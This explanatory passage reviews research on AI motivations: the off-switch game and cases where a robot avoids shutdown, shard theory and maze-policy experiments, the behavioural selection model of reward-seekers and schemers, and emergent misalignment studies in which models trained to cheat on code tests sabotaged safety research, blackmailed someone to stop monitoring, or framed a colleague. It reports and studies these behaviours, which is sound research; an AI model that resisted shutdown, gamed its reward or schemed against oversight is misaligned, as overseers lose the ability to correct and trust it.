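The robot does best by letting the human decide whether to switch it off. If it replaced its uncertainty with the average value of 2, it would have no reason to wait for that decision. The averaging result does not apply here because the robot learns something about the objective from the human's decision.

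More generally, let U be the value of the plan and π(U) the probability that the human lets it go ahead. The advantage of deferring over the better of the other two options is

Δ = E[π(U) U] − max(E[U], 0),

which is 6 − 2 = 4 in the example. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this advantage is never negative if the human chooses rationally, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad.

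The robot remains an expected utility maximiser. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes this clear by treating the plan's value as something Nature chooses before the robot moves, so uncertainty about the objective becomes ordinary uncertainty about the world. The robot accepts shutdown because its goal is to give the human whatever the human wants. An agent that wants only paperclips, but isn't sure whether red or blue ones count, has no such reason to defer unless it expects people to know the answer.

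### When the advantage of deferring disappears

The advantage of deferring shrinks as the robot becomes more certain, and at complete certainty it is zero. If the plan is good with probability 0.99, carrying it out is worth 9.8 and deferring is worth 9.9, so acting immediately is better if the delay from deferring loses more than 0.1. This is awkward for a safety measure, because a robot that learns from people will usually grow more confident about what they want, whether or not it is right.

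Human error has a similar effect. Suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. In the first example, deferring is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e,

which is more than 2 only if e is less than 0.4. With equal stakes on both sides, a robot that leans towards acting should defer only if the human is less likely to make a mistake than the plan is to be bad. A robot that is 99% confident would defer only to someone who errs less than 1% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the sensible version of this case, a self-driving car that should not offer its off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. A robot that wrongly regards adults as toddlers would follow the same reasoning.

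In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon analyse a related game in which the robot learns from the human's stated preferences. They show that if the human makes mistakes, the robot will stay under supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about the human's utility instead of relying on a single best guess. Forcing people to choose between options they cannot compare makes matters worse, because it makes them look less reliable to the robot.

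Even a rational human may lack information. If the robot has conclusive private evidence that a plan is worth +10, and the human would veto it without that evidence, deferring is worth 0 and acting is worth 10. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies such cases and finds that under the best strategy the robot sometimes avoids shutdown, although it and the human share a goal. Letting them exchange a limited amount of information can even make the robot defer less.

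The robot may also have sources of information other than the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it could disable its off switch, learn about the objective in some other way and then decide. If it learned everything the human knows without losing any utility, this would also be worth 6 in the example. Neth (2025) adds in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that an AI agent might not value learning, or might doubt that deferring would teach it what people really prefer.

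Making a robot as uncertain as possible would not solve these problems. A robot that knows too little about what people want cannot pick good plans to propose, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the resulting loss grows with the number of plans it can choose from. In their simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had.

### Many values inside one system

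The robot in the off-switch game is uncertain about a fact outside itself. A system could also have many partly conflicting values of its own, with no fact about which one is correct. Quintin Pope describes such a system as a continuous distribution over possible internal agents. Pope helped develop shard theory, an account of how people and AI systems acquire values.

Pope starts from a neural network with three layers. We usually call the whole network one agent, but we could equally call it three agents that pass messages to each other, since the training process would be the same. Suppose that training rewards manipulating people, solving maths problems and helping people. In an extreme case, each layer specialises in one of these tasks, and the reward for each task changes only the layer that performs it. The layer that solves maths problems then never acquires values about helping or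 manipulating people. The network's behaviour is a compromise between layers with different values.

Real networks do not divide so neatly, because rewards overlap and training adjusts many parts of a network that had little to do with a given success. Pope therefore expects a continuous range of overlapping internal agents instead of a short list. A shard is a region of that range where many agents cluster around similar values. On this view, a value has no single true version, just as a bell curve has no single true sample. Pope hopes that such a system's values could overlap with human values without matching them exactly.

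Pope also expects these systems to need something like moral reflection. Suppose a person with everyday rules against stealing and killing adopts utilitarianism to decide which charity to support. The new principle also applies to stealing and killing, where it may conflict with the old rules. The person can revise the principle, limit it to charity or give it up. Pope thinks AI systems with many learned values would have to negotiate between them in the same way.

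We can call parts of any network agents, even when the network maximises a single function, so this doesn't rule out a single utility function. The substantive claim is that different parts carry different values. Even then, the network could have a single utility function, because if the parts always have the same weights, their combined choices maximise the weighted average of their values. Pope's "distribution" describes how values are spread through a network, but we can't use it to predict behaviour unless we also know how those values combine.

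Researchers could test whether different parts of a network hold different values by disabling small regions of it. If they do, this should sometimes weaken one value and leave the others largely intact. But a network that computes one weighted sum from separate terms could show the same pattern, so researchers would also have to measure how the system trades one value against another in many situations. If the weights are fixed, the exchange rate should stay the same after accounting for everything that affects the outcomes. If the rate changes with irrelevant features of the situation, an average with fixed weights describes the system poorly.

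Another test is whether a model's choices vary together. Suppose a model has one set of values that favours animals and another that favours economic growth, and each determines its choices half the time. If the same set applies throughout a conversation, a model that chooses animals on one question should do so on the next. If the variation is instead independent noise on each question, the answers should agree only half the time. The forced-choice studies can't distinguish these possibilities because they look at each comparison separately and then pool the answers. Researchers could do so by asking several related questions within one conversation and repeating this over many conversations, provided they also checked that the model wasn't just keeping its answers consistent with earlier ones.

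## Influences on decisions that depend on context

Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory in September 2022. Under this theory, learning leaves an agent with many separate influences on its decisions, called shards, each active only in some contexts. The theory therefore predicts that the rate at which a trained system trades one value for another will change with the situation.

### How a baby comes to want juice

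Pope and Turner's main example is a baby whose brain has built-in circuitry that delivers a reward when it tastes sugar. The baby doesn't start out wanting juice. The preference develops in stages:

1. *A reflex.* The baby happens to grab a juice pouch in front of it and drinks. The reward strengthens whatever computation produced the movement, so the baby becomes more likely to grab a pouch when it sees one. Grabbing in other situations changes much less.
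2. *A concept.* Meanwhile, the baby is learning to predict what it will see and feel, and so builds up a model of the world. One day a pouch is behind it, out of sight. The baby happens to turn round, sees the pouch and drinks. The reward now strengthens turning round when the baby's model of the world has juice behind it. The influence no longer depends on seeing the juice.
3. *A plan.* The baby learns to predict the results of its own movements. Rewards then strengthen rules such as "if this movement would bring a pouch into view, make it", which amount to crude planning.

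Other rewards produce other shards, such as one for the company of adults. A baby that turns towards the juice, then towards a friendly adult, then back to the juice may get neither, so learning favours settling on one plan. When the juice shard is active, it makes plans that lead to juice more likely and perhaps other plans less likely, which Pope and Turner call bidding.

Leon Lang describes a simple version for neural networks in *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*. Each active shard adds something to the scores of certain actions, and the network turns the totals into probabilities, much as a language model does when it picks a token. If shard k adds bₖ(a) to the score of action a, then

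P(a) = exp(Σ bₖ(a)) / Σ_c exp(Σ bₖ(c)),

where the sums over k include only the active shards, and c runs over all available actions. Suppose the juice shard adds 2 to turning left, towards the juice, and the company shard adds 1 to turning right, towards an adult. The baby turns left 73% of the time. If it has no idea that there is juice in the room, the juice shard is inactive and the figure falls to 27%.

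An expected utility maximiser would instead predict and score the outcome of each plan, then pick the best plan. A shard's influence depends on what has worked before. If recalling juice has tended to lead to plans that involve juice, rewards will have strengthened that habit. They won't have strengthened a better tactic that the baby has never tried. But some AI systems do score outcomes, because their designers built in a component for it. Lang's example is MuZero, a game-playing system that appears to search for actions with a high predicted value.

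### What kind of thing is a shard?

Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) describes someone who wants pretzels only when near a bag of them. If this person had a fixed utility function that valued pretzels, they would go out and buy some. A function that applied only near the bag would still rank every outcome it covered, so the person might fill their pockets before leaving the room. A pretzel shard, an influence on decisions that is active near the bag, may just make the person reach for it. Several shards can also be active at once, so the person need not have a single utility function even within one context.

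Shards are usually simpler than subagents, the smaller agents that some theories place inside a larger one. A subagent has goals and makes plans to achieve them. Pope and Turner estimate that most shards are optimisers only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat is, although some may become sophisticated enough to negotiate with each other. Shards also must be learned, whereas some subagent theories allow inborn drives.

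An observer can still fit a utility function to the pretzel eater. If outcomes can include the context, Shah's recipe guarantees that one exists, such as a function that values eating pretzels whenever a bag is nearby. Shard theory's distinctive claim is about the mechanism that produces behavior, and critics find that claim vague. The AI researcher Lawrence Chan complained in December 2022 that the theory had no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one in a given agent. It also did not specify how much weight each shard has or how a planner combines their bids.

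Lang adds that "shard" is largely a name for some of the computations an agent has learned, and that naming them predicts nothing. The name also doesn't cover everything the agent learns, because shards include only computations that helped to bring about rewards. If an agent happens to spin round just before it reaches a reward, training may strengthen the spinning too, but the spinning isn't part of any shard. In a comment on Jacy Reese Anthis's *Unpacking "Shard Theory" as Hunch, Question, Theory, and Insight*, Turner conceded that calling shard theory a theory may have been a mistake. Turner did offer an informal prediction about an agent trained in mazes where the exit is always red and always in the right half. The agent should learn to go right when nothing red is in view, and to approach red things when it sees them.

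Richard Ngo's criticism is harsher. Many machine learning researchers already assume that a neural network is a set of heuristics, and Ngo thinks shard theory mostly restates this. Ngo finds it more interesting to ask how simple heuristics combine into something that pursues goals. For example, ordinary concern for other people can develop into a utilitarian outlook that governs everything a person does. Ngo argues that the theory's supporters, by insisting that shards are not full agents, neglect the steps between simple heuristics and full agents.

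Turner replies that "a set of heuristics" suggests a collection of shallow statistical rules, while shard theory describes heuristics that build on each other until they produce intelligence. The juice example supports this, since it goes from a reflex to a plan in identifiable steps. But it explains little about how a crude planner becomes able to reflect on its own values, and Turner agrees that this gap is substantial.

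### Nine separate claims

One can accept some parts of shard theory and reject others. Chan divided the theory into nine theses, which the table groups by whether they concern the structure of a trained agent, how it learns, or the role of reward.

| Thesis | Subject |
|---|---|
| 1. Agents are made up of shards | Structure |
| 2. Most shards respond to concepts in the agent's model of the world, such as juice, and not to raw sensations or reward | Structure |
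| 3. Active shards bid for plans in ways that reinforcement has shaped | Structure and learning |
| 4. The reward function is a poor description of what the agent ends up pursuing | Reward |
| 5. The shards that behave most like agents will take control | Structure |
| 6. Values depend heavily on the course of training, and little on the network's architecture | Learning |
| 7. Developers can reliably shape an agent's final values by changing when and for what they reward it | Reward |
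| 8. "Goal misgeneralisation", where an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations, is not a separate problem for alignment | Reward |
| 9. The theory describes well how people form values | Learning |

The seventh thesis is much stronger than the first. Chan points to small networks that learn addition on a clock face by combining waves of certain frequencies. Four networks trained with the same data and settings but different random starting points ended up using different frequencies. If such accidents also affect values, choosing the rewards will not be enough to control those values. The number of main frequencies also depended on the architecture. One kind of network used three to five, and another of similar size used up to fifty.

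The psychologist Geoffrey Miller uses evidence from genetics to challenge the ninth thesis, arguing that many human values are too heritable for shard theory to be right. Turner answers this kind of objection by pointing out that mathematical ability is heritable too, although the genome probably contains no mathematics. Genes could influence values in the same indirect way, by changing how the brain learns. The ninth thesis could also be false without affecting the others, since shard theory might still describe AI systems well even if it is wrong about people.

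Chan's main objection to the fourth thesis is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. An agent that heads for red squares does well as long as every exit is red. Fewer such shortcuts keep working across thousands of different tasks, so an agent that pursues reward itself should outperform agents that rely on shortcuts.

Turner replies that training can reinforce only what an agent actually does. Suppose AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft, could earn a million points of reward through a glitch that requires 300 exact actions. A reward maximiser would use the glitch, but AlphaStar would almost certainly never find it, so training would never reinforce its use. Turner does not rule out the outcome Chan fears, and in the same debate gave a probability of 2% to 5% that agents will base their decisions mainly on something very close to reward, and about 60%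 that they will value reward for its own sake to some extent.

The disagreement is largely about exploration. Lang describes how an agent that has a strong drive to try new things and understands its own training might become curious about setting its reward to a high value. A language model trained on text about reinforcement learning can think about reward before it has ever gamed a reward. Training therefore has more opportunities to strengthen such thoughts than it had to teach AlphaStar the glitch.

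### Cheese and corners in a maze

The main early test of shard theory used a network that Lauro Langosco and others had trained to find cheese in mazes. The network trained on 100,000 computer-generated mazes and received a reward of 10 each time it reached the cheese. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares in the top-right corner. When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze afterward, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner instead.

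Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, asked whether the situation determined which of the two it pursued. They collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some point, which they called the decision square. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. Three distances raised the accuracy to 82.4%:

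- from the cheese to the top-right corner, in a straight line
- from the decision square to the cheese, in steps
- from the decision square to the cheese, in a straight line

The network was more likely to go for the cheese when these distances were short.

This pattern does not by itself rule out a fixed utility function, because discounting can produce it without changing the agent's goals or their weights. Suppose an agent values the cheese at 10 and the corner at 6, and discounts both by 5% per step. If the corner is 10 steps away, it is worth 3.6. Cheese 5 steps away is worth 7.7, so the agent goes to the cheese. Cheese 25 steps away is worth 2.8, so the agent goes to the corner.

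Other details fit this rival explanation less well. If an agent discounts in this way, its choices should depend on how far away the corner is, but the distance from the decision square to the corner did not, on its own, help predict the network's choices. The best single predictor was the distance from the cheese to the region where it had always been in training. Shard theory would predict this because, in that theory, rewards strengthen an influence in contexts similar to those where it led to reward.

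The straight-line distance to the cheese also seems to affect the decision, although a good route planner should use only the number of steps. Mini and colleagues infer that seeing cheese nearby activates the goal of reaching it. But leaving this distance out lowered the accuracy only to 81.7%. Among thirteen networks trained with different cheese regions, the distance had no effect in three and the opposite effect in one.

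About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. By visual inspection, the researchers found eleven channels with high values where the cheese was. To test what these channels do, they replaced the channels' values with values from another maze. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the network's most likely move at the decision square changed in 11% of cases. When the cheese was in a different place, the move changed in 40%. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not only, by carrying the location of the cheese.

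The team could often redirect the network by changing one number out of 32,768. When they set one value in one of these channels to 5.5, the network tended to go to the corresponding part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. They scored these edits by the average probability of each step along the direct route to the target, which was 0.647 for edits to one channel and 0.695 for edits to all eleven. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so other parts of the network must track its location too. Targets far from the route to the top-right corner were harder to reach.

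In another experiment, the team recorded the network's internal activity with and without cheese in a maze, then subtracted the difference while the network was running. This made the network much less likely to go for the cheese. In many mazes, the effect was the same as removing the cheese, which suggests that the change affected the network's perception more than its goals. False information about a target's location could redirect an ordinary single-goal agent in the same way.

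Adding the "corner" difference made the network more likely to seek the corner. When the team also subtracted the "cheese" difference, each change still had its usual effect. This is better evidence for two goals, because it shows that the two influences are at least partly separate. However, adding the "cheese" difference did not make the network more likely to seek cheese, and subtracting the "corner" difference did not make it less likely to seek the corner. If each difference measured the strength of a goal, we would expect both to work in both directions.

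Turner, who supervised the study, believes the team found shards. The results support the first thesis for this network, which has at least two partly separate influences whose effects depend on the layout of the maze. They provide little evidence about the third thesis, because nobody identified a planner that the influences act on. The team studied a fully trained network, so they could not watch a reflex develop into a plan, the part of the theory that goes beyond "a set of heuristics".

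### Training an agent to value diamonds

Thesis 7 would matter most for a system far more capable than a maze solver. *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* is a story about how developers might train such a system to make large numbers of diamonds. Diamonds stand in for human values because they are much simpler to define. The story addresses only whether developers could instil a chosen value, and Turner allows the finished AI to kill everyone.

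Training begins with a network that already has a concept of diamonds from predicting other data. Developers reward it for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching other objects put in their place. The network has no understanding of its training yet, so it can't pretend. Developers then give it harder tasks, such as chess and mazes, with a diamond at the end of each. Different tasks call on different skills, but the diamond is always present, so the diamond shard grows strongest and becomes active in the widest range of situations. When the AI eventually understands its training, it protects its interest in diamonds, because losing that interest would lead to fewer diamonds.

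Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, doubts that this would work. He argues that training only on diamonds would not produce general intelligence, and that tasks demanding enough thought to do so would also reward other aims, such as understanding the world. The AI might also come to value things that are associated with diamonds, such as glitter or being close to a diamond.

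Soares worries most about what happens when the AI starts to reflect on its values and resolve conflicts between them. Someone may enjoy mocking a rival group much more than they feel uneasy about it, but on reflection they may stop because of the unease. Similarly, the shard that is strongest in training might not survive the AI's reflection.

Turner accepts that the AI would acquire other aims and sees no harm in this if the diamond shard is strong. He agrees that the AI might learn the wrong concept, but considers this a solvable research problem. An AI that decides mainly on the basis of diamonds would, on reflection, reject any change to its values that it expected to lead to fewer diamonds. The enjoyment of mockery loses out to other strong values, such as kindness, because it conflicts directly with them. Turner thinks we can anticipate such conflicts.

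This reply works only if the diamond shard controls the AI's decisions when the AI begins to reflect, and shard theory gives us reason to doubt that. If influences depend on context, one that developed while the AI was collecting diamonds may be weak when the AI is examining its own code. A critic in the same debate suggested that shards for seeking power or doing science would have more influence at that point because they would be more closely tied to planning. Another participant proposed extending the training to reflection, by rewarding the AI when it concludes that it wants more diamonds. Turner lists the problem among the proposal's open questions. The story ends with the shards merging into a single utility function, which raises further questions.

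### Looking for shards in language models

Language models are a new source of evidence because many of them write out their reasoning before they answer. In *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, a 2026 forum discussion, one participant judges that shard theory describes fairly well how current models make decisions, since they are not maximisers and do not usually treat reward as their goal. The participant expects both traits to change as models become more intelligent and reflect more, which would make the theory less useful for aligning later systems.

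The sensitivity to wording that Ajayi and colleagues found is consistent with shards but is only weak evidence for them, because a model with one fixed set of values could also misread some questions. In a stronger test, modeled on the maze study, researchers would look for internal activity that carries a particular value, change it, and check whether this affects decisions in the contexts where training had rewarded that value but not elsewhere.

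Drori proposes another approach in *Operationalizing the definition of a shard*. Pope and Turner define a shard as computations "downstream of similar historical reinforcement events", so Drori suggests grouping the events by how each one changes the network's parameters. Researchers could train a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks data down into a small number of recurring components, on thousands of these changes. Each component would then count as a shard.

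This would turn the definition into something researchers can compute, though Drori offers it as an experiment for someone to try. Storing the changes would take a lot of memory, and the autoencoder could become too large to train. The changes also might not break down into a few components. Drori is optimistic because Mukherjee and others found in 2025 that reinforcement learning alters only a small part of a language model's parameters.

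## Dispositions of a whole policy

Shard theory is a claim about what happens inside a trained system. A more cautious approach is to describe the dispositions of the whole policy, meaning how it tends to act in various circumstances, and to attribute a goal to the system only where this helps predict what it will do.

We need that condition because we can always invent a goal that fits a policy but predicts nothing new about it, as Shah's recipe shows. By contrast, assuming that a chess program is trying to win helps us predict how it will respond to a new position, which a list of its past moves can't do.

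### Three reasons never to lie

Suppose an assistant has never lied to a user in any test. At least three explanations fit:

- *A rule.* The assistant does not tell users anything it believes to be false. It treats this as a limit on its own actions, not as a way to achieve something else.
- *A trait.* The assistant is honest. Not lying is one of several habits that go together, such as admitting mistakes and not misleading people with selective truths.
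- *A goal.* The assistant wants users to keep trusting it, and lying is usually a bad way to bring that about.

In most conversations all three assistants would give the same answers. They come apart in less ordinary cases:

| Situation | Rule | Trait | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true but misleading answer would please the user | May give it | Does not give it | Gives it if the user is unlikely to notice |
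| The assistant negotiates with a supplier for the user | May lie to the supplier | Does not lie | Lies if the user would not mind |
| A lie that nobody will ever discover would please the user | Does not lie | Does not lie | Lies |
| One lie now would prevent ten lies later | Does not lie | Probably does not lie | Lies if this preserves more trust |

The explanations also lead to different predictions about further training. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) consider an assistant that has to keep its operator's instructions secret. If a user asks about them, the assistant could pretend not to know or say that it can't share them. Marks and colleagues predict that training the assistant to pretend would make it more willing to lie in general. If its honesty were only a narrow rule, the same training might just teach it an exception.

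A system can also deceive people without simulating a dishonest character or having a dishonest goal. In another example, a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system misleads its users even though Bob is sincere and Alice is never asked. We would miss this deception if we checked each character's honesty, but we would catch it if we described what the whole policy does.

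### Patterns that cause their own selection

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model in December 2025 to predict which motivations training will produce. It deals in "cognitive patterns", which are computations inside an AI that affect its actions. One way to define a pattern's influence is to disable it and measure how much the probabilities of the AI's actions change:

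influence = Σ Q(a) ln(Q(a)/P(a)),

where P(a) is the normal probability of action a and Q(a) is its probability with the pattern disabled. If an AI normally cheats on a test 60% of the time, and would cheat 10% of the time without a certain pattern, that pattern's influence is 0.55. It would be zero if disabling the pattern changed nothing.

Training increases the influence of some patterns and reduces that of others. We should therefore expect a finished system to contain patterns whose effects on behaviour caused training to select them. The model represents this with a causal graph. For an AI that learns to write code, a simplified version runs:

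actions → passed tests and a high score from a reward model → reward → influence in deployment → long-term results

Reward leads to influence because it strengthens the computations behind rewarded actions, as in shard theory. To judge how well a motivation would do, we find what it aims at on the graph and ask whether an AI that pursued that aim would also gain influence in deployment.

An AI that wants only to pass correct tests does fairly well in training, but it loses reward when a test is faulty or when the reward model scores something else higher. Training also favours an AI that wants a high number in the log file of its rewards, as long as the AI can raise that number only by earning rewards. Once it learns to edit the file, it can raise the number without earning rewards, and the advantage disappears. How well a motivation does in training can therefore depend on what the AI is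 able to do.

Three types of motivation do as well as possible on this graph:

- *Fitness-seekers* want influence in deployment for its own sake, or something that leads directly to it, such as reward.
- *Schemers* want something further along, such as a world full of paperclips decades from now. They perform well in training because they need influence in deployment to get it.
- *Mixtures of proxies* want several things that come earlier on the graph, such as passing tests when they write code and pleasing the user when they chat. They can include rules and habits, and, like shards, they may depend on context.

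The motivation developers intend, such as following instructions, is not on the list. It does as well as the listed motivations only if following instructions always earns the most reward, which is hard to guarantee.

In training, perfect examples of all three types would behave identically, because each would do whatever leads to selection. Even a complete record of that behaviour would therefore give us no reason to favour one type. Training behaviour can also leave it unclear what an AI believes. If an AI loses reward for refusing to cheat on a faulty test, it may come to want the reward or conclude that its developers want it to cheat. Telling it that they don't want this should be enough to stop it only in the second case.

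### Telling fitness-seekers apart

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* divides fitness-seekers further, by what exactly they want. A reward-seeker wants a high reward for the current episode, which covers all the actions that share a reward. A return-seeker cares only about the return on its current action,

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …,

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a discount. If the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, every action's return equals the episode's reward, so the two types behave alike. An influence-seeker wants to be the system that does the work after deployment, even if this means giving up reward.

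Developers could try to tell these types apart with an "honest test", in which they truthfully offer the AI full control of its weights and training inside an isolated container and see what it does. A reward-seeker should set its reward to the maximum, even if it knows its developers will then retrain it. An influence-seeker should decline, because accepting could reveal its motives and lead developers not to deploy it.

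A schemer has the same reason to decline, so passing the test doesn't show that an AI has good motivations. The test also fails if the AI doesn't believe the offer. Redwood Research warns that developers who keep training away the motivations they can detect may end up with motivations they can't detect. This prediction comes from the causal graph, not from an experiment, but it assumes only that some bad motivations are harder to detect than others.

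### What breaks the tie

Behaviour in training cannot settle which type an AI is, so the behavioural selection model also relies on priors, which are reasons to expect some motivations more than others before considering how much reward they earn. Several of these priors conflict. A single goal that applies everywhere may take fewer parameters to store than many separate proxies, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers. But proxies are faster to use, because the AI doesn't have to work out how each action serves a distant goal. Schemers also need to reason that they should seek reward only while it helps with their real goal. That reasoning never changes what they do in training, so it may disappear, turning the schemer into a fitness-seeker.

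According to the counting argument, schemers are more likely because there are far more possible long-term goals than ways to seek fitness. Critics reply that we can't infer anything from the number of possible goals unless we know how likely a neural network is to learn each one. This seems right, since language models learn to write English even though there are far more ways to write nonsense.

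The order of events in training can also matter. An AI that gets caught and penalised for crude cheating early on may never try a subtler form that would have been rewarded. Mallen has since stressed that the model leaves out how an AI's motivations might change when it reflects on them, and that this could be the main influence.

For current language models, the most important prior probably comes from pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Many models probably never discover ways to cheat that would have earned more reward, just as AlphaStar would have missed its glitch, so their behaviour stays closer to what pretraining taught them.

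### One character among many

The persona selection model is an account of what that prior contains. In one of Marks and colleagues' examples, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To predict how the story continues, a language model has to represent what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. Marks and colleagues propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many such characters, or personas. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished model behaves.

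*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona by the characteristics that persist across everything one speaker writes. Someone who is formal at work and casual with friends still has one persona, as long as their values stay the same. A persona is more like a trait than a rule, and we can predict behaviour if we know both the persona and the situation.

The model also predicts the side effects of training. When training rewards an answer, we should ask what sort of character would have given it, because the Assistant will become more like that character. In its strictest form, this amounts to updating beliefs by Bayes' rule:

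P(character | prompt, answer) ∝ P(answer | prompt, character) × P(character)

Suppose the Assistant starts out 95% likely to be well-meaning and 5% likely to be malicious. When someone asks for ordinary code, a well-meaning programmer writes insecure code 1% of the time and a malicious one 50% of the time. After one insecure answer, the probability that the Assistant is malicious rises to 72%. But if the user asked for insecure code, and both characters would supply it 90% of the time, the probability stays at 5%. Marks and colleagues think this strict Bayesian account goes beyond the evidence, but it shows why training on the same answer can have different effects after different prompts.

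### From cheating on code to wider misbehaviour

The best evidence for this model of motivation comes from experiments in which narrow training had broad effects. Jan Betley and others fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The fine-tuned model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. When the requests asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching, the effect did not appear in the standard tests.

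Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes a similar result. When the company trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks, Claude also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. These effects disappeared when the researchers explicitly asked for the cheating during training. Anthropic compares this to the difference between a child who learns to bully and one who learns to play a bully in a school play.

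In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced both halves of this result with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests could run. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. They scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combination of ten measures of misalignment, including a scenario in which the model could blackmail someone to stop the installation of a system that would monitor it. When the training prompt described cheating as acceptable, the models still learned to cheat, but their scores were close to those of models that had never learned to.

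Other attempts found weaker effects. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four open models at the UK AI Security Institute. All four learned to cheat under most settings, but the misalignment that followed varied. After one training run, Olmo 32B framed a human colleague for misconduct in 27% of trials, yet gave misaligned answers to only 1.2% of Betley's questions. GPT-OSS-120B showed little increase in misalignment. Asking the models to cheat did not measurably reduce misalignment, although Golechha and colleagues agree that those results are too noisy to support firm conclusions.

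OpenAI's results were also mixed. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested a version of o3-mini that had learned to cheat on about 80% of programming tasks. It scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, but it deceived users and sabotaged oversight more often than a version that had not learned to cheat. Cheating seems to spread to other kinds of misconduct, but in these experiments it did not usually produce a generally malicious character.

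### Characters inside the network

Wang and colleagues also looked for personas in GPT-4o's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder to split this activity into 2.1 million components, and identified the ones that became most active after fine-tuning on insecure code or bad advice. In ordinary text, the component with the strongest effect on misalignment responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" component made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Training one misaligned model on just 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. This is easier to explain if the earlier fine-tuning had brought out an existing character than if it had built a new one.

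Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar components in four open models. Strengthening a single component produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They searched a million web documents for the sources of these components and found recurring stories about villains and domination, which supports the claim that the characters come from pretraining.

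The persona explanation is less convincing when it is used to explain surprising results after the fact. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found that a model also became misaligned after training on unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. They suggest that the model somehow perceived bad intent in these answers. That may be right, but few people would have used the persona explanation to predict this result.

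### What asking for the behaviour leaves behind

Tan and colleagues coined the term "inoculation prompting" for requesting unwanted behaviour during training. In their simplest test, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts said "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English once the researchers removed that instruction. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour across all prompts.

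But misaligned behaviour can survive in particular contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) reused the dataset in which users request insecure code for teaching. GPT-4.1 models trained on it gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the questions resembled the training prompts. GPT-4o showed hardly any such effect. Similarly, GPT-4o trained on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful answers was misaligned less than 0.4% of the time in standard tests, but 25% of the time when it had to format its answers as Python strings.

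Dubiński and colleagues call these "conditional personas". If a harmless change of format can bring out a different character, we need to know when each character appears as well as what it is like. In that case, the persona selection model resembles shard theory, except that it has whole characters in place of separate influences.

### Is there anything behind the character?

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an AI's behaviour the Assistant explains, and they describe a range of views. At one end, the language model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant but has no aims of its own. At the other, it is like a shoggoth, an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and has goals we can't infer from the mask. On a view in between, a simple mechanism selects which character to present, as in the Alice and Bob example.

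One of their experiments is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model merely predicts text. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user offers to flip a coin to choose the Assistant's task. Heads means an easy probability problem, and tails means a script for poisoning a city's water. The model had to continue the *user's* message, so it was not writing as the Assistant. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the message, it consistently favoured the task that Claude prefers, while the model before post-training (all the training that follows pretraining) usually gave both results about equal probability. The experiment doesn't establish whether the Assistant's preferences affect everything the model writes or the model has acquired preferences of its own, though either may be the case.

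Post-training also seems to add abilities. According to *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), only post-trained models can recognise when they are generating text themselves. They seem to be recognising the Assistant, so this doesn't imply a hidden agent. But reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour with no characters to draw on, as it did in programs that learned Go and chess without human examples. Anthropic is therefore unsure whether the persona selection model will remain accurate as post-training grows. In the terms of the behavioural selection model, more selection would reduce the influence of the prior.

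### Designing a character

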